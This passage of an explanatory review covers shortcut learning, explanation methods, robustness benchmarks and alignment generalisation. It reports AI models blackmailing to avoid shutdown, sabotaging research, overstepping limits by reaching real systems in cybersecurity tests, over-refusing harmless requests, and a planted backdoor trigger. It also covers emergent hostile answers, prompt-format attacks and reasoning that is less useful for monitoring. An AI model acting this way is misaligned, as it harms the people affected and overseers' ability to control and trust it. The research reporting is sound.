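|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty model only if they had been warned about possible shortcuts and saw explanations from TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for someone who does not know what to look for. Their results allow a slightly more favourable conclusion, since people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the faulty model a point lower even without a warning, but a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying it.

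*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all, based on a score designed to compare all types of explanation. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanations, so part of the disagreement may be about how to measure success.

### Deleting parts of an image without greying them out

Methods such as LIME, which mask parts of an image, can themselves create a distribution shift. A photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so a network may react to the holes instead of the missing content. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a partly masked panda as a soccer ball.

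*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using vision transformers, which cut each image into square tiles (the "tokens" of the title) and can process any subset of them. Kang and colleagues delete one of an image's 196 tiles at a time and record how far the network's confidence in the correct label falls. Their score is the largest fall for any tile outside the labelled object divided by the largest fall for any tile inside it. A score above 1 means that the most influential tile lies outside the object.

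They compared three networks with the same architecture but different training. One learned from labels in the usual way. The other two, DINO and MAE, used self-supervised training, which learns from the images themselves. The table gives average scores on ImageNet photographs:

| Training | Images all three networks got right | Images at least one network got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.64 | 0.94 |
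| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 |

On the easier images, DINO relied on the surroundings much less than the network trained with labels, but MAE relied on them slightly more, so training without labels did not reliably prevent this reliance. The scores varied a lot between images, with standard deviations about as large as the averages or larger. The method also found individual photographs in which the most influential tiles covered a watermark.

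But a high score does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Among correctly classified images, the classes with the highest scores were ping-pong balls, ice-hockey pucks and space bars. These objects are tiny, and a person would also recognise a space bar mainly from the keyboard around it. Kang and colleagues say the score measures reliance on anything outside the labelled region, and they have not checked it against known shortcuts.

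Deleting one tile at a time can also miss a shortcut that appears in many places. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, for example, most individual regions were enough to identify the hospital. If a network used this information, deleting any one region might change its prediction very little, so every region would get a low score.

### Why good predictions cannot certify the reasons behind them

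Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that a developer has to examine how a model decides, because tests of its predictions can't rule out a hidden fault. They consider every measure that depends only on the inputs, the true labels and the model's predictions under the distribution $P$ used for testing. This includes accuracy and calibration. Their theorem states that for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and any $\gamma$ between 0 and ½, there are two models $f$ and $f'$ and a later distribution $P'$ such that:

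1. Every such measure gives the same result for $f$ and $f'$ on $P$.
2. The explanation fidelity of $f$ is 1 and that of $f'$ is at most $1-\beta$.
3. On $P'$, the accuracy of $f'$ is at least $\gamma$ lower than that of $f$.

Fidelity here means one minus the distance between a model's profile of sensitivities to its input features and a reference profile.

The proof adds a feature $v$ that is always zero in $P$, such as a trigger phrase that never occurs in the test data. Model $f$ ignores $v$, and $f'$ gives it a large weight $W$. Because $W\times 0=0$, the two models make identical predictions on $P$. But their sensitivities to $v$ differ by $W$, and $f'$ starts making mistakes when $v$ equals 1 in some of the new data. In a numerical example with $W=8$, accuracy on the new data was 82% for $f$ and 41% for $f'$. A second theorem covers features that are nearly constant in $P$.

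The theorem is correct but easy to overstate. It is close to the swapping rule that Aaronson and colleagues describe for cats and dogs, and both hold because the test data contain no information about $v$. The theorem also assumes a reference profile that belongs to the better model. Without one, a developer could see that the models differ in their sensitivity to $v$ but not which is right, since $v$ might be a real sign of disease that never appears at the test hospital.

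The theorem also doesn't show that outsiders need access to a model's internals. Shakhovska and colleagues write that buyers of a closed model cannot certify it against this fault before use, but that is true only if they test it on data from $P$. DeGrave and colleagues altered X-rays and observed the outputs to confirm the shortcuts they had found. Any user of a closed model could do the same, though it is hard to know what to alter.

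Examining the model's explanations may not be enough either. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on data with a planted trigger phrase. When the phrase appeared in 20% of one class's training examples, adding it to texts of the other class changed the prediction 99% of the time. Their usual check on predictions showed nothing abnormal, as the theorem implies, but integrated gradients, computed on texts without the trigger, also missed it. They call this a boundary case and accept that an explanation need not reveal every dormant fault.

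Their more favourable example is a simple linear classifier that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. As they planted a rare cue in more of the training messages, the share of an attacker's messages that the classifier misclassified rose from 28% to 88%. Its accuracy on similarly altered validation data rose from 73% to 89%, while its attributions drifted away from the reference. But the drift reached only 0.18, below their own limit of 0.20 for a trustworthy explanation, so the compromised classifier would still have passed.

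When they trained the Telegram classifier on January's messages and tested it on later months, its predictions became less reliable, but its attribution profile barely changed. This is mostly because they took the profile from the linear classifier's coefficients, which later data cannot alter. A stable explanation therefore does not show that the model still works. Training on too little data did change the profile. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found that attributions usually became a little less faithful under shift.

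### Removing a shortcut after finding it

In the newsgroup experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues also had online workers with no training in machine learning repair the classifier. In each of three rounds, the workers read LIME's explanations and marked words that seemed irrelevant to religion, and the researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the separate web pages improved, although the workers had never seen those pages. Workers spent an average of 3.6 minutes per round, and by the end they had deleted about 200 words.

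This is the most complete success among these studies, because people used explanations to remove shortcuts and the classifier then generalised better. But shortcuts are unusually easy to remove from text classifiers of this kind, because each word is a separate feature. A developer can't delete "the look of a portable scanner" from an X-ray in the same way. Removing one shortcut can also lead a model to rely on another. After the message headers were removed, the newsgroup classifier used the names of frequent posters.

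### Do interpretable models generalise better?

Some researchers would rather build models that need no separate explanation. An additive model with pairs, or GA²M, adds up functions of one or two features each:

$$f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

A developer can plot every $f_i$ as a curve and every $f_{ij}$ as a heat map, notice if the prediction depends on something odd, and delete the term responsible.

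Dimitriadis and colleagues tested whether such models also predict unfamiliar data better. They built one from smooth curves and compared it with LightGBM, a leading method that combines many decision trees. For each of 40 tabular datasets, a search algorithm chose the test set by finding regions that were hard to predict from the rest of the data. They measured performance by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

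The comparison used 22 of the datasets. The additive model's $R^2$ dropped less than LightGBM's on 18 of them, and its average drop was smaller by 0.247 (95% confidence interval 0.048 to 0.488).

The median advantage, 0.12, is smaller than the average. The largest difference, 2.12, comes from a dataset of laptop prices on which both models had a negative $R^2$ in the new region. Dimitriadis and colleagues' rule was to exclude such datasets, and without this one the average advantage falls to 0.158. The rule also removed two datasets on which the additive model had an $R^2$ of −111 and −232, compared with about −5.5 for LightGBM on each. Smooth curves may therefore extrapolate better in many cases and far worse in a few.

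Dimitriadis and colleagues study only diversity shift and leave shifts that break a spurious correlation for future work. An additive model has no special protection against those shifts. If it were trained on the shape and colour of the digits in Coloured MNIST, it would rely on colour like any other model that minimises average error. But a developer could see the colour term in the additive model and remove it, if they knew that colour was the wrong feature.

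## Tests of language models

It is hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution for a language model. Developers first train these models on text from much of the public web, a stage called pretraining, and often keep that text secret, so outsiders have to guess what a model has not seen. NIST's definition of robustness avoids this guesswork because it requires only steady performance under a variety of circumstances. But if the training data covered all those circumstances, steady performance is little evidence of how the model will handle unfamiliar ones.

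The later stages of training are easier to study. After pretraining, developers use a much smaller set of examples to teach a model to follow instructions, solve problems or refuse harmful requests. They know what is in that set, so they can measure how far its effects extend beyond those examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did this for reasoning and found that the gains shrank as problems became less like the training examples.

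### Four scores in one average

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and later six smaller open models, on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Their score for OOD robustness is an average of four parts:

$$\text{OOD score}=\frac{A_{\text{style}}+R_{\text{news}}+A_{\text{example style}}+A_{\text{example topic}}}{4}$$

- $A_{\text{style}}$ is the model's accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative after software has rewritten it, for instance in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible.
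- $R_{\text{news}}$ is its reliability on 263 multiple-choice questions about news from early 2023. GPT-4 generally knew nothing of events after September 2021.
- $A_{\text{example style}}$ is its accuracy on the rewritten sentences when the prompt also contains eight worked examples, in the original style or the new one.
- $A_{\text{example topic}}$ is its accuracy on news questions from 2020 when the prompt contains five worked examples from another subject, such as machine learning.

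Reliability counts a refusal as a success. If the model refuses a share $r$ of the questions and answers a share $m$ of the others correctly, then

$$R=r+(1-r)\,m$$

The table shows the results for three models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta:

| Part of the score | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed style | 81.1 | 75.0 | 87.9 |
| Unfamiliar news | 99.8 | 80.2 | 95.6 |
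| Examples, various styles | 83.8 | 72.1 | 87.7 |
| Examples, other topics | 37.9 | 67.0 | 78.9 |
| Average | 75.7 | 73.6 | 87.5 |

Judged by average score, the Llama model looks slightly more robust than GPT-3.5, even though it scored 29 points lower when the examples came from other topics. Its lead depends on the news questions. Without them, it would average 67.6 and GPT-3.5 would average 71.4.

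A model that declined to answer every news question would score 100. The Llama model scored 99.8, which matches one wrong answer in 526 attempts (the 263 questions, each asked with and without an "I don't know" option). It can't have known much about events after its training, so it almost certainly declined nearly all the questions. Declining is sensible, but it means this part tests whether a model detects unfamiliar inputs, while the other three parts test whether it gets them right.

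The OOD score also leaves out the drawbacks of refusing too many questions. With the "I don't know" option, GPT-4 refused 89.0% of the 2023 questions instead of 72.6%, which raised its reliability. But it also refused 36.7% of the 2020 questions instead of 14.7%, and its accuracy on them fell from 77.4% to 60.8%. The score includes only the change on the 2023 questions.

Worked examples made GPT-3.5 refuse fewer questions but get more wrong. Without examples, it got 73.5% of the 2020 questions right, refused 15.9% and got 10.6% wrong. With five examples of the same kind of question, it got 72.1% right, refused 1.3% and got 26.6% wrong. A likely explanation is that every example had an answer, so the model learned to always give one. GPT-4 also refused less often with examples, but its accuracy rose to 84.4%.

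Whether the rewritten sentences were unfamiliar to the models is a matter of judgement. Wang and colleagues treat Shakespeare and the Bible as OOD, and tweets as closer to the training data because the internet is full of them. Yet the web also holds many copies of Shakespeare and the Bible. Film reviews in biblical English are rare, but the rewriting may have damaged their meaning as well as their style. GPT-3.5 scored 80.0% on the Shakespearean versions when the rewriting software always used the likeliest wording, and 64.6% when less likely wording was allowed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that testing OOD robustness requires situations absent from the model's training data, and that they could only hypothesise which those were.

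Using dates avoids some of this guesswork, but such a test stops working for newer models. News from early 2023 is probably in the training data of current models, so refusing to answer questions about it, which was once correct, would now be a failure.

DecodingTrust gives little support to the single-cause argument. GPT-4 had the highest OOD score of the eight models and the lowest fairness score, 63.7, while four of the open models scored 100 for fairness. The fairness score is based on demographic parity, which a model satisfies perfectly if it gives everyone the same answer. Wang and colleagues warn that a model can score high on fairness and still predict poorly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that robustness and fairness conflict, and it can't show whether they share a cause.

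### Benchmarks with fresh questions

*TrustLLM* (2024) extended this kind of testing to 16 models and six dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a review of 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language processing, points out that neither TrustLLM nor DecodingTrust measures explainability. These benchmarks therefore cannot test whether robustness, fairness and explainability improve together. However, the review describes a 2024 study in which methods that improved either fairness or explainability did not reliably improve the other.

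Both benchmarks use fixed questions, which can leak into later training data. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents TrustGen, which generates new test cases instead. One module gathers source material, for example with a web-browsing agent. A second turns the material into test cases, and a third varies their wording and format so that a result doesn't depend on one phrasing. TrustGen covers language models, models that generate images from text, and models that take both images and text.

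Most of the models got fairly high overall scores, and some open models matched or beat the leading proprietary ones. Huang and colleagues also found that some models were so cautious that they refused harmless requests, a fault that would raise their news scores in DecodingTrust. They warn that a high score doesn't make a model trustworthy in every context.

Using questions written after a model was trained avoids sample contamination, since the model can't have memorised them. It does less to avoid domain contamination, because a new arithmetic problem or request for dangerous advice may still closely resemble thousands of training examples. A generator that builds tests from web material is also likely to produce familiar kinds of question.

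*TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures safety, privacy and fairness in language diffusion models. Most language models write from left to right, but these start with a blank answer and can fill in its words in any order. TrustLDM has no OOD score, but its main result is about a change of format. With an ordinary request and a blank answer, the four models gave harmful responses at most 3% of the time. The rate rose when the testers placed text after the blank. For one model, even text warning of the harm the request could cause raised the rate from 3% to 36%. Text designed to mislead the model had much larger effects.

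A plausible reason is that safety training had mostly used blank answers, so the models learned to refuse only in that format. If so, this is a failure of OOD generalisation, even though a user would find the harmful request itself familiar.

### The coin at the end of the level

A trained network can also behave wrongly while keeping its abilities. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play it, rewarding it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

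During testing, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places. The network still avoided the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system outside its training distribution keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue a goal its developer did not intend.

This is another example of non-identifiability. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so the intended rule had no advantage. The failure became less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some training levels, because the two rules then earned different rewards.

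An image classifier that mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel has simply got the answer wrong, whereas the CoinRun network competently did something that nobody had asked for. This is harmless in a game, but the same pattern could be more dangerous than incompetence in a system that can act in the world. Saying that the network had a "goal" may be an overstatement, though, because a network that had learned to keep moving right and jump over obstacles would behave the same way without representing the end of the level as something to reach.

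### Insecure code and harmful advice

A model can also learn a broader rule than its developer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

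The training examples fit at least two rules, which are to write insecure code and to act against the user's interests in general. Betley and colleagues separated these by changing the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The code was still insecure, but it no longer implied bad intent, and the hostile answers to other questions disappeared. What the model learned therefore depended on the apparent reason for the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

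Most of the model's answers were normal, even on questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen to bring the problem out. But a developer who tested only the model's coding would have had no warning that its advice had changed too.

### Teaching reasons along with behaviour

Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developer wants. It cannot cover every situation, so it has to generalise. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well it does so in Claude, Anthropic's language model. In earlier tests, Claude 4 models worked on their own in fictional dilemmas, using tools such as email, and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

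Kutasov and colleagues think this happened because nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats with a user, without tools. In the dilemmas, the model seems to have relied instead on what it had learned from web text about how an AI in such a story behaves. In one test, for instance, Claude misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a different name.

They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

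| Additional training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training a language model on thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation as the test helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI explained its choice worked much better. Examples in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma were the most efficient, achieving the same result with about 28 times less data, even though the AI did not face the dilemma itself.

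The advantage of training on advice was clearer in separate audits. In an automated assessment of many other situations, training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best overall. A released model shows a similar pattern. Anthropic included test-like dilemmas in the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the broader methods.

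The experiment doesn't show how much it helped that the training data differed from the test, because Claude had also rewritten the advice in each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no additional training, so the quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal.

Kutasov and colleagues also compared many versions of their data on the same three tests. This resembles the test-domain validation that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warned about, so the very low rates are probably underestimates. The separate assessment is better evidence because the training data was not modelled on it.

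Several other results suggest that broad training carries over. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that models generalise better from alignment training if they first learn the content of the document that specifies their behaviour.

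### Can training against a benchmark carry over?

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success with training aimed directly at benchmarks. They used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in other models, including deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to get around safety training. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, checked its scores on several safety benchmarks and tried again.

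The best methods reduced the targeted faults and largely preserved the models' general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits over many turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse.

This is evidence against the view that training on a test only improves scores on that test. It is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, because their study was a harder test of generalisation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents optimised scores on several benchmarks for the same fault at once, so a trick that worked on only one benchmark was less likely to succeed. The further tests then looked for that fault in other settings. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether training against a few kinds of misconduct would prevent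 other kinds.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The statement explains the team's priorities and doesn't report an experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But the team has access to the models and their training. The statement also came seven months after their colleagues published *Teaching Claude Why*, and it suggests that the methods described there have not solved the problem.

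Lindsey adds that poor generalisation may become harder to notice as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intent. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team therefore wants to inspect models' internal activity directly.

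### A proof that no training document contained

The best evidence that language models can go beyond their training data comes from mathematics. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ numbers add up to zero. A simple algorithm needs about $n^2$ steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted it with an exponent of 1.9992. The paper also refuted a similar hypothesis about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

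In a note on the paper, Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened. The practical gain is tiny, but the hypothesis was about whether any such improvement was possible. For a billion numbers, $n^{1.9992}$ is only about 1.6% smaller than $n^2$, and that ignores any extra work within each step.

The model can't have copied this proof, because nobody had found one. It can't have repeated the prevailing view either, since computer scientists had built many other results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. The proof may well combine known techniques, in which case it resembles cross-bias generalisation, which combines familiar elements in a new way. That is still generalisation, of a kind sceptics have often doubted language models could manage. A shortcut can't explain it, because a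 proof that merely looked like other proofs would have failed when mathematicians checked it.

However, one proof shows only what a model can do, while reliable behaviour depends on what it does every time. A researcher can let a model try a problem repeatedly and discard the failures. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one proof. Nobody can discard an action that has already done harm, and a system that acts properly 99.9% of the time would have a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent actions.

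The validity of a mathematical proof also doesn't depend on the model's training data, and a reader can check the proof without knowing how the model found it. No comparable check can establish from a model's good behaviour in one setting that it will behave well in the next. In CoinRun, the agent's skill carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not, so more evidence of skill would not have shown whether the agent would pursue the coin.

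Similar failures have occurred outside games. Anthropic's *Alignment* page reports four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Their hacking skills worked on the real systems, but according to Anthropic's assessment, the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The false instruction partly explains the models' behaviour, and four incidents don't show how often such failures occur. But the models would have stopped if they had learned to do so when evidence contradicted their instructions.
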